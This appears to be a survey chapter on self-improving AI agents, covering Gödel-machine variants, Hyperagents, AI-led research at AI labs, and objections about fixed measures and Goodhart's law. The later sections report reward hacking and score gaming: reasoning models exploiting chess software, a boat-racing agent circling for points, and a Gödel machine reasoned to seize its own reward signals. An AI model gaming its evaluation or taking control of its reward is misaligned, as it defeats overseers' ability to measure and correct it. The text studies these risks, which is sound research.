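The Darwin Gödel Machine lets coding agents edit their own code, but people wrote the two parts that guide its search: the formula that chooses which agent to modify next, and the prompt given to a separate model that proposes what to change. From late 2025, researchers worked on both parts, mostly by replacing hand-written rules with better hand-written ones. Hyperagents, a project at Meta, went further by moving the part that plans improvements into the program the agents can edit.

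### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent both favour agents with high benchmark scores as parents, on the assumption that better coders produce better descendants. Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026). After each search, they compared each agent's score, which had guided the search, with the best score any of its descendants reached. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.27.

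These correlations are weak partly because an agent can be good at fixing bugs in other projects but bad at choosing changes to itself, and partly because a change with no immediate benefit may make a later improvement possible. Scores from a few dozen tasks are also noisy, which would weaken the correlation even if coding and self-improvement were the same skill.

Wang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. What they want to know is how good the best agent in the clade will be when the search ends. They estimate this from the tests so far:

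clade estimate = tasks solved by the agent and its descendants / tasks attempted by the agent and its descendants

Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks, and its two children solved 8 and 7 of 20. Agent B solved 9 of 20, and its two children solved 12 and 13. A's own score is higher, at 60% to B's 45%. But the clade estimate, which pools each agent's results with its children's, favors B, with 34 of 60 (57%) to A's 27 of 60 (45%).

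The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses agents by Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its estimate and picks the agent with the highest draw. The agent with the highest estimate therefore does not always win. The more tests a clade has taken, the narrower its distribution. The program also narrows all the distributions as its budget runs out, so it explores early and concentrates on the strongest clades later. In a choice between A and B, A would win about 10% of the draws at the start of a run and about 4% with half the budget left.

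The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing agents from editing them. It tests one agent on one task at a time and creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead gives every working child agent a fixed set of tests, even if an older agent looks more promising.

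The clade estimate predicted descendants' best scores better than the other two measures, with correlations of 0.78 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own tests and the branch that contained the best descendant. These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the lead on the SWE-bench tasks is small, at 0.51 against 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent's measure, though the lead on Polyglot grows. Some of the advantage may come from pooling more tests, which reduces noise.

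### In what sense it approximates a Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a program that knew the true clade measure, as opposed to the estimate, could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Their theorem applies to a simplified setting:

- Only the success rate of the final agent counts, and nothing earns a reward before then.
- The program can repeat any test under the same conditions.
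- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Every self-modification costs one unit of a fixed budget.

In this setting, a Gödel machine has to choose between a parent and its child, with a known number of modifications left. The value of choosing the child equals the clade measure, which is the expected success rate of the best agent the child's line will produce. A program given this number for both agents could compare them without a proof.

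The theorem's assumptions remove much of what made the original problem hard. Schmidhuber's machine has a single run, receives rewards throughout it, and uses some of its time on every step of its proof search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also has to estimate the true measure, which depends on the best agent a clade will produce in the future, by averaging the clade's past results. Testing the stronger agents more often moves this average towards the best agent's result, but the theorem does not limit how wrong the estimate can be. The program therefore approximates a Gödel machine in the quantity it estimates, but has no guarantee about any particular choice.

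With a budget of 800 tests for each method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score on the 60 SWE-bench tasks from 40.0% to 56.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent reached 50.0% before repeated errors stopped it partway through its budget. On Polyglot, all three started at 20.3% and reached 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4% respectively. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be due to chance. Its saving in computing time is clearer: it used 517 processor-hours on the SWE-bench tasks against the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231, and 347 on Polyglot against 2,385, partly because it runs tests and edits in parallel.

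A larger run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests. With GPT-5 mini as the model, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the final agent on tasks the search had not used from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. It solved 40.1% of them. With the same model, the original agent solved 34.8%, and SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved 39.6%. The paper's claim of "human-level" performance refers to this kind of comparison with human-designed agents, not with human programmers.

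### Choosing edits before testing them

A clade estimate is of little use for a new agent because the agent has no descendants or test results. Darzi and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling treats all new agents alike until their first test, regardless of their code. Their program is designed to predict an edit's value from its text.

The program first proposes 96 edits and tests each one. A standard text-embedding model turns each edit into a list of 1,536 numbers, which a random projection reduces to eight. The program then fits a linear formula that predicts an edited agent's score from these eight numbers and the parent's score. The formula stays fixed from then on. At each of 24 steps, the program proposes eight edits, tests only the one with the highest predicted score, and keeps the four best agents to date as possible parents.

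Darzi and colleagues compared this method with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents, giving both the same total number of tests. They ran each method twelve times and scored the final agents on problems neither search had used. These were 100 problems from HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, and 145 from Polyglot.

| Model and benchmark | Original agent | Choosing parents by clade | Predicting the value of edits |
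|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

Predicting how edits would score gave better results each time, but only slightly. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, which includes zero. The predictions were weak, and their rank correlations with the measured scores were between 0.18 and 0.34. The 96 practice edits used about two-thirds of the testing budget. The results are more useful as independent evidence that choosing parents by clade improves agents on unseen problems, here by about 4 to 7 points.

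### Comparing failures

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine base each edit on one agent's attempt at one task. When the attempt fails, its record often does not show whether the cause was a general weakness or a quirk of the task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents and adds two kinds of edit that use more of the archive. In one, the agent compares its attempts at two tasks and looks for a pattern. In the other, it compares its failed attempt with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage. It then tries to work out what that agent did differently and adapt the idea, rather than copying the code.

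If a failed task depends on ten parts of an agent's code and two are faulty, editing one of the ten at random has a 20% chance of reaching a fault. If a second failure has the same cause and depends on only four of those parts, including both faulty ones, choosing from those four raises the chance to 50%. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result in a simplified model. The argument assumes that the two failures share a cause. If they don't, the parts common to both may contain no fault.

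Experiments with the Mendel Gödel Machine used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, and allowed 200 tests and 24 edits per search. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the original agent scored 68.3%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent 73.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine's 78.3%. The gap was much larger on the Polyglot subset, where they scored 50.8%, 77.9% and 93.2% respectively. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent evolved on Polyglot also improved on two benchmarks it had not trained on, from 16.7% to 26.7% on part of SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks, and from 41.7% to 55.0% on part of SWE-bench Multilingual. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent got slightly worse on SWE-bench Pro and gained almost nothing on SWE-bench Multilingual.

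Removing either new kind of edit reduced the Polyglot score, to 79.7% without comparisons between tasks and 74.6% without comparisons between agents. The 74.6% is below the 77.9% scored by the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither kind. The two kinds may work only together, but the result of a single search may also depend heavily on luck. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

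### Limiting the chance of ever keeping a bad change

None of these programs controls how often it accepts a change that scored well only by luck. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The method limits the probability that the machine will accept even one change that is not an improvement over its whole run. This addresses Yudkowsky's worry that small risks add up over many self-modifications.

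The method limits the total chance of error and assigns part of it to each test. For example, a designer might allow a 5% chance of ever accepting a bad change. The first test could use 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and each later test half as much as the one before. The total never exceeds 5%, no matter how many changes the machine tests.

However, later tests need much stronger evidence. Suppose the old agent's true success rate is 50% and the new one's is 55%, and each attempts its own random sample of tasks. For the new agent to have an even chance of passing the first test, each agent must attempt about 760 tasks, more than SWE-bench Verified contains. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of about $350 for 60 tasks, testing one agent would cost about $4,400. By the twentieth test, each agent would need about 5,700 tasks. A designer can reduce these numbers by giving both agents the same tasks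 or by using up the allowance more slowly, but small gains will remain expensive to confirm.

The guarantee is also weaker than a proof of the target theorem. It covers only the chosen measure, and it compares the new version with the old one, not with what the machine might find by waiting. Wu and colleagues tested the method in numerical and synthetic experiments, where they could check how often it made mistakes. The method would have discarded two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, as would any rule that accepts only improvements.

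### Hyperagents

In all the programs described so far, people decide how an agent should look for improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed prompt suits coding, because an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at editing its own code. Getting better at a task like writing poetry would not help an agent edit its code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026, revised in November) removes the fixed prompt. Two of the researchers, Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, had also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the task and a meta agent that edits the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can edit itself.

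The first hyperagent is very simple. Its task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the answer. Its meta agent can run commands and edit files, and its whole instruction is to modify any part of the code. It can read earlier agents' code and test results and see how many rounds remain. In each round:

1. The program chooses parents from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.
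2. Each parent's meta agent writes a modified copy of the whole hyperagent, which may have a different task agent, a different meta agent or both.
3. The program tests the copy's task agent and adds the copy to the archive if it runs.

The meta agent never takes a test of its own. A better meta agent survives only because its descendants' task agents score well.

Zhang and colleagues used four kinds of task. The first was Polyglot. In the second, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the third, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour during training, for a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the function had to make the robot walk forward, but in the final test the agent had to write a new one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The fourth, grading solutions to Olympiad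 mathematics problems, tested transfer.

The hyperagent's median score over five runs on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. This gain of 18.3 points is close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 16.5, though the designers had not tailored the hyperagent to coding. The next table shows median scores on unseen paper-review and robot-reward tasks after 100 rounds.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
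|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent, before any changes | 0% | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with its coding prompt | 0% | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with a prompt rewritten for these tasks | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| Existing human-written solution | 63% | 0.348 |

Full hyperagents beat the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine and both reduced versions by statistically significant margins. They did about as well as a Darwin Gödel Machine whose prompt people had rewritten for the tasks, with a lead that was not statistically significant.

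The zeros in the paper-review column exaggerate the improvement. The question has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the first agent scored 0% because it did not answer in the required format. A median of zero suggests that the typical run of the weaker versions never fixed this problem. Much of the rise from 0% to 71% came from learning the format, and the gain in judging papers is better measured from about 50%.

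### Does a better improver work on a new task?

To test whether the meta agents had become better at improving agents, Zhang and colleagues moved them to mathematics grading. They held each meta agent fixed so that the result would measure what it had already learned. They then let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds and measured how much the best one gained on unseen solutions.

The first meta agent produced a median gain of 0 points, and so did agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine runs with rewritten prompts. Hyperagents from the paper-review and robot runs produced a gain of 63 points. In a further experiment, moving only the meta agent part of the hyperagent gave a gain of 62 points, while moving only the task agent part gave 10.

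This is the most direct evidence so far that a language-model agent can improve its own method of improvement. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, this experiment separates skill at improving agents from the effects of better starting code, and the meta agents worked on a task they had never seen.

Exactly what they had learned is less certain. The researchers point to two features that meta agents had added without being told to. One was a tracker that recorded scores over time and showed whether recent changes had helped. The other was a memory of conclusions and plans. In one entry, a meta agent wrote that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine them. These features would be useful for almost any task. But the mathematics graders also started at 0% because of the answer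 format, so some of the 63 points probably came from correcting the format. A harder test would start with a task agent that already gave valid answers.

In one experiment that partly does this, Zhang and colleagues combined a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, an existing grader, and ran the search for 200 rounds. Accuracy on the full grading benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, a useful gain but much smaller than 63 points.

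The head start also faded. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median of 64%, and runs that began with the first hyperagent reached 61%, a difference that was not significant. The transferred meta agents had already reached 63% after 50 rounds without changing. Transfer saved time, but the later rounds added almost nothing. The researchers suggest that scores may be harder to raise at that level, but these runs give no sign that the gain factor r stayed above 1.

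Zhang and colleagues mention the potential for self-accelerating progress in their abstract, but they write that the experiments "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### What each system can edit

The table compares the main designs from the Gödel machine to Hyperagents.

| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed | What decides which changes last |
|---|---|---|---|
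| Gödel machine | All its software, including the proof searcher, axioms and utility function | The hardware | A proof that switching now beats carrying on |
| STOP | The improver | The model, the meta-utility and the loop that runs the rounds | The current improver's choice, normally the version with the highest score |
| Gödel Agent | Its code for solving tasks and for improving itself | The model's weights and the sample problems | The agent's own decision, after it measures its performance |
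| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Its own codebase | The model, the benchmarks and the utility formula | The version with the highest utility makes the next change |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agents | The models, the prompt for proposing changes, the parent formula and the benchmark | Working agents stay, and those with high scores and few children are likelier parents |
| Huxley-Gödel and Mendel Gödel Machines | The coding agents | The models, the kinds of edit, the clade formula and the benchmark | All agents stay in the tree, and those with successful clades are likelier parents |
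| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds and the parent formula | Working agents stay, and those with high scores and few children are likelier parents |

The acceptance rule changed. A Gödel machine decides once whether to adopt a rewrite, whereas the programs with archives keep nearly every working version, so the important decision is which version to build on next. A mistake does less harm in these programs, but only because their tests are repeatable and their agents run in a sandbox.

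Hyperagents lets agents edit more of the improvement procedure than the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but less than Schmidhuber's design allows. Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator and the formula for selecting parents fixed to prevent agents from gaming their scores and to keep runs comparable, though they let agents edit the formula in preliminary experiments. They describe editing the evaluation, and eventually the hardware, as future work, and note that every system built in practice has some fixed boundary.

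### AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

None of the language-model programs in the table changes its model's weights. The companies that train such models do this, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models were doing a growing share of the work.

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from at most a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and it noted that it had used its own models to rate the work for the second figure. The share of merged code measures volume, so people could still be making all the important decisions even if Claude writes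 most of the code.

Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

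*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes an outside test which suggests that people are still needed for parts of research other than engineering. The test gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

This work resembles the middle stages of Yudkowsky's plan, in which the AI does much of the work and people still supply the important ideas. In one respect it is closer to seed AI than a scaffold search is, because the research can produce a model with better weights, which then helps to build the next one. But the system that improves is a company, including its researchers, computing centres and outside data, as Hanson expected. No single program understands and redesigns itself. The new model is a successor that people train and decide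 to use, so Claude is not rewriting itself when it writes training code.

The reported shares also do not measure recursive improvement. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, if people spend time checking the work, or larger, if Claude also speeds up the other 74% or runs experiments that nobody would have tried otherwise. To show that the loop was accelerating, the companies would have to measure how much each new model sped up the development of the next, with computing power and staff held constant.

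## The objection that self-improvement only optimises a fixed measure

A Gödel machine judges a rewrite by its utility function, and the language-model agents judge one by test scores. Critics object that such a system can only get better at whatever its measure counts. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) divides the field by whether the measure stays fixed. Improvement against a fixed, external evaluator tends to converge, and people can check it. Improvement may not converge if the system also changes the criteria, because there is then no fixed standard.

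The objection combines four claims: that the system never questions its goal, that it cannot go beyond its axioms, that great advances come from exploring without a target, and that any measure eventually diverges from what people wanted. Only two of the critics discussed here name seed AI or the Gödel machine. The others write about evolution, intelligence or machine learning in general, so applying their claims to these designs requires a further argument.

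### When a Gödel machine would change its goal

A Gödel machine can rewrite its utility function, and even the form of its target theorem, but only if it proves that the new version is better according to the old one. Readers asked Schmidhuber whether the machine could switch to a bogus utility function under which it could expect big rewards in the near future. He answered that it could not, because it would have to prove that the switch was worthwhile under its present function.

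Suppose a Gödel machine writes software, and its utility is the number of tests its programs will pass. If the machine stays unchanged, they will pass 100. A programmer wants it to value readable code too. With a utility function that added points for readability, the machine would spend some of its time on clear names and comments, and its programs would pass only 95 tests. The new function might give the changed machine 115 points (95 for tests plus 20 for readability) and the unchanged machine 105 (100 plus 5). But the target theorem uses the old function, under which the scores are 95 and 100, so the machine cannot prove that the change is worthwhile and does not make it.

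The machine would still write readable code as a means to its goal, for example if clearer code helped it find mistakes and pass 103 tests. It might even adopt the new function if the benefit were large enough. If the programmer offered a faster computer in return, and the machine could prove that it would then pass 105 tests despite the time it spent on readability, the change would be justified under the old function, and the machine would from then on value readability for its own sake.

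In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese (2014) objects on ethical grounds to giving a seed AI fixed goals. He argues that it is wrong to hold any self-modifying agent to a preset utility function that never decays, because such an agent values its autonomy above all. In his view, a seed AI should form its own ethical system and keep revising it. He thinks it even worse to tie a seed AI to human moral codes, since people would build it to surpass human thought. This argument assumes that a seed AI would want to determine its own goals. The machine in the example has no such wish, and would acquire one only if its utility function gave it a reason to.

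Yudkowsky and many other safety researchers consider goal preservation desirable. If an AI's goals could drift with every rewrite, giving it good goals at the start would not protect anyone later. Yudkowsky usually compares a goal-preserving AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. For a similar reason, AERA's designers barred it from changing how it manages its motivations.

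Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an idealised agent would preserve its goals. The answer depends on how the agent evaluates its own future:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It would gladly adopt a function that gives the highest possible value to everything, such as one that counts every test as passed.
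- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present function but does not foresee how a rewrite will change its behaviour. It may lose its goals by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present function and foresees the effects of a rewrite. It makes only those changes that are harmless by its present standards.

A Gödel machine is realistic in this sense, because the target theorem applies the present utility function to everything the new software would do. But the result describes agents that plan perfectly, so a real system that misjudged a rewrite could still lose its goals. The Löbian obstacle also makes it hard for a proof-based system to judge a successor.

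A utility function can also stay the same while the actions that maximise it change. If a machine's utility were the total of its users' monthly ratings, the machine would start writing readable code as soon as it learned that users wanted it to. Yudkowsky's institute considered a far more ambitious goal of this kind, Coherent Extrapolated Volition. As Cortese describes it, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people were smarter and more inclined to agree, and its highest-level utility function would never decay. The AI's conclusions about what to do could still change a great deal.

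Cortese proposes a different safeguard. Before each round of self-improvement, the AI would have to raise human intelligence to the level it was about to reach, and use a test to check that they matched. He presents this as a way to avoid needing a goal that survives every rewrite. But the safeguard itself depends on such a goal, because an AI that was free to revise its values could stop treating this step as necessary.

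The language-model agents described earlier do not choose their overall goals. Researchers choose the benchmark, question it, and can replace it between runs, as OpenAI did when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified.

### Is a Gödel machine confined to its axioms?

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues criticised the Gödel machine in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (October 2026). They consider it the most rigorous account of a program that treats its own rules as data, but argue that it "remains bound to the deductive closure of its starting formalism", meaning everything that follows from its first axioms. In their view, a system that has to justify every change from those axioms will eventually settle into what the axioms already implied.

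Hegelich and colleagues rest part of their case on a misreading. They write that the machine may replace its axioms only with theorems it can derive from the original ones, but Schmidhuber gives this as an example of a useful change, not as a restriction. *switchprog* can overwrite the axioms with anything, provided the machine first proves from the old axioms that doing so is useful. The old axioms limit which changes the machine can justify, but the software it switches to need not obey the same limit. For instance, the machine might prove that a program that learns by trial and error will earn more reward than the proof searcher, and then hand control to that program. The program could then adopt methods that nobody could have justified from the axioms.

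The machine can also use its observations to prove theorems that its starting axioms alone do not imply. Suppose the axioms state that a lever pays out with a fixed probability on each press, and that this probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If the machine presses the lever three times and it pays out each time, the machine can prove that the probability is 0.8 with a confidence of 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%.

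What a machine can learn in this way does depend on what its axioms allow. Suppose the lever pays out on every second press. After 100 presses and 50 payouts, the machine would still assign equal probability to 0.2 and 0.8, because both fit the total equally badly. It could never conclude that the payouts alternate, because its axioms rule this out, so Hegelich and colleagues are right in this case.

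A designer can avoid the problem by choosing a broader axiom, such as Schmidhuber's assumption that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. That assumption covers the alternating lever and every other pattern a program could produce. It also allows far more possibilities, so the machine may need more observations and longer proofs before it can justify anything. The designer can also choose any precisely defined utility function, so the machine is not confined to one kind of goal.

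Hegelich and colleagues also argue, more generally, that no system with a fixed description, fixed rules and a fixed starting point can generate a history that contains irreducible new information. This resembles Mahoney's result that a series of programs, each writing the next without outside input, gains very little information. Their argument applies to any closed program, including one built to their own design, and they accept that connecting a finite number of such agents does not remove the limit. A Gödel machine is not closed, because it receives inputs from its environment.

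Hegelich and colleagues would replace the proof that a change is useful with two requirements. The successor must be able to represent the old system's valid reasoning, and it must settle at least one question the old system could not decide. A bad change can meet both requirements. For example, adding the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to arithmetic preserves every old theorem and settles a question the old system could not decide, but settles it wrongly.

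They acknowledge that several extensions may meet the conditions, that an extension may introduce new contradictions, and that the system needs a further way to choose. Any such method is an acceptance rule, so it needs some standard for which extension is better. Their proposal lets the system adopt ideas it could not have proved, but the system still needs a measure.

### Exploring without a target

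Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argued in 2015 that a search aimed directly at an ambitious goal often fails, because the steps that lead there do not look like progress. Suppose a program steers a robot through a maze and scores higher the closer the robot gets to the exit. It may keep sending the robot into a dead end right beside the exit when the only way out begins in the opposite direction. Stanley and Lehman called these intermediate steps "stepping stones", and recommended collecting new and interesting results without asking whether they bring the goal closer.

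Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the example of POET, a system that trains a population of simulated agents, each with its own terrain to cross. POET keeps altering the terrains and periodically moves agents from one to another. Some agents eventually crossed terrains that direct training could not solve.

Neither argument is about the Gödel machine, which has a partial defence. Its target theorem covers everything that would follow a rewrite, so the machine can accept a change that lowers its rewards at first if it can prove that they will rise enough later. But the value of a stepping stone is usually clear only afterwards, so the machine will often be unable to find such a proof.

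The archives of recent agents come closer to what Stanley and Lehman recommended. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, can build on agents that scored lower than their parents. But test scores still influence which agents it builds on, so its search still has a target.

In *Bio-Reflective Architectures for Evolutionary Innovation*, Hickinbotham and Stepney make a related criticism of self-modifying programs in general. A program that changes itself according to preset metrics can respond only to what those metrics measure, and it may miss innovative solutions. They would prefer to copy biology, where natural selection acts on a population and no designer sets a purpose.

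Researchers have built many populations of programs that copy themselves with mutations. Hickinbotham and Stepney report that these populations have produced innovations but seem to reach an upper limit on complexity. They suspect that the way the programs copy themselves causes this limit. Whatever the cause, progress can stall even when nobody has set the programs a task.

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) reject the usual definition of intelligence as skill at solving given problems or reaching given goals. They describe it as the process by which agents, and the sense they make of the world, first form. The Gödel machine does leave this process out, since its designer has to supply its goal before it starts. But their definition gives no way to tell which of two versions of a program is better, and without some measure we cannot say that a change to a program is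 an improvement.

### Can a fixed measure produce endless novelty?

Hughes and colleagues give a precise definition of open-endedness, which makes it possible to ask whether a fixed measure rules it out. An observer watches a system produce a series of things, such as programs or strategies, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in the observer's prediction of item T after seeing the first t items, and let E stand for the average over any randomness. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

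- **Novelty:** for any t and any T > t, there is a later item T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition means that the series always has a later item that is harder to predict. The second means that seeing more of the series makes later items easier to predict. For example, an observer who has seen 10 programs might have an expected error of 3 for program 11 and 6 for program 20. If the expected error for program 20 falls to 4 after the observer has seen 15 programs, the series is both novel and learnable so far.

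Random static on a television fails the first condition because the observer soon learns all there is to know about it. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels fails the second because earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one.

One of Hughes and colleagues' own examples shows that a fixed measure can produce open-ended behaviour. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, trained by playing against itself with the unchanging aim of winning. It kept finding strategies that expert players found surprising and could learn from. Each improvement gave AlphaGo a stronger opponent, so the same aim kept producing new problems. However, its discoveries were limited to Go, and this kind of self-play could not lead it to new science.

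In other examples the supply of new problems ran low. An agent called AdA trained on a collection of 25 billion task variants in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. They expect POET to level off too, once its agents can cross every terrain its format allows.

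A coding agent that is scored on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified has a much smaller supply of problems. Once it solved all 500, the score would no longer reward improvement, except perhaps in cost or speed. A fixed list of tasks is therefore a more serious limit than a fixed goal such as winning.

### Is "interesting" a measure?

Under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, the advice to pursue whatever is interesting still relies on a fixed measure, which belongs to the observer. What counts as interesting depends on how the observer calculates prediction error. An observer who tries to predict only how fast programs run will find different programs interesting from one who tries to predict how they work. The observer must choose the calculation in advance, without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore what the system produced and find almost anything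 open-ended.

A measure of this kind does not favour any particular result for long. Schmidhuber used the same idea in artificial curiosity, which he began working on more than a decade before the Gödel machine. He proposed rewarding a learning agent for improvements in its predictions. If its error on some pattern falls from 10 to 6, the agent gets a reward of 4. If the error then falls to 5, it gets a reward of 1. When the error stops falling, the rewards stop, and the agent has to find something else to learn. It gets no reward for random static, because it cannot learn to predict it.

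The behaviour that these rewards favour changes over time, even though their formula stays fixed. Because the formula is precisely defined, a designer could include it in a Gödel machine's utility function.

Hughes and colleagues worry that an open-ended system could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins, and they do not know how to direct such a system towards a goal while keeping it open-ended. One of their suggestions is to include a "proxy observer", probably based on a foundation model, that predicts what people would find new and interesting. The system would then search for whatever the proxy rated highly, which might differ from what people actually find interesting.

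*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a program in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. A new evaluator can replace an old one only after passing a check against an external anchor that the program does not control. When one reviewer of papers replaces another, the program can also give the agents harder tests by bringing back papers that the old reviewer accepted. The measure can therefore change during a run, but the fixed anchor still determines which new measures are acceptable.

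### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply it to machine learning in general. Their standard example is an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent earned points for passing checkpoints and learned to circle endlessly, collecting points without finishing the race. They also mention reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, that were told to beat a chess program. When the models judged their opponent too strong, they often exploited flaws in the software that ran the game.

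Let M be the measure, G the real goal, and ξ = M − G the gap between them. Selecting for high M favours candidates with a high G, but also those with a large gap. Maier and colleagues draw on recent mathematical work which suggests that the outcome depends mostly on how common extreme values of G and ξ are. If extreme values of G are more common than extreme gaps, stronger selection keeps helping (the "benign" case). As extreme gaps become more common relative to extreme values of G, selection first becomes useless (the "weak" case) and then harmful (the "strong" case).

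Searching through more edits can make an agent worse. Suppose a program tries some of 1,000 proposed edits to an agent and keeps the one with the highest score. Of these edits, 999 change both the agent's score and its real quality by at most 5 points. The other exploits a flaw in the test, raising the score by 100 points while making the agent 20 points worse. The more edits the program tries, the more likely it is to find this one and keep it.

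| Edits tried | Chance of keeping a harmful edit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

The program is more likely to come across a harmful edit in the last row than in the first, although the edits themselves are no worse. It will always choose a harmful edit over an honest one.

More capable agents may also find such flaws more often. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarises experiments by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents exploited a flawed reward more effectively. Beyond a certain level of capability, their true performance dropped sharply. This is a particular concern for self-improving agents, which become more capable while the measure stays the same.

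In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined a measure as "unhackable" if raising the expected score can never lower the expected true reward. According to *The Self-Improvement Problem*, they also showed that measures generally lack this property.

A proof can establish that a rewrite raises the measure M, but it does not protect against the gap ξ, which does not appear in the target theorem. If a Gödel machine's utility is the sum of its reward signals, and it can prove that taking control of those signals would bring more reward, it will take control of them. The rule that protects its utility function does not prevent this, because the function stays the same.

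Maier and colleagues consider the strong case a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human preferences are complex, so a measure leaves out many things that can get worse while the score rises. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and they call for limiting optimisation, for example by stopping training early or restricting the model's size.

The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. Any practical measure leaves things out, but the mathematical results cover only certain families of probability distributions, and not knowing how common extreme gaps are does not show that they are common. Nobody can be sure that a given limit is low enough if the breaking point cannot be located. A limit would probably reduce the risk, but by an unknown amount.

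### Score gaming in self-improving agents

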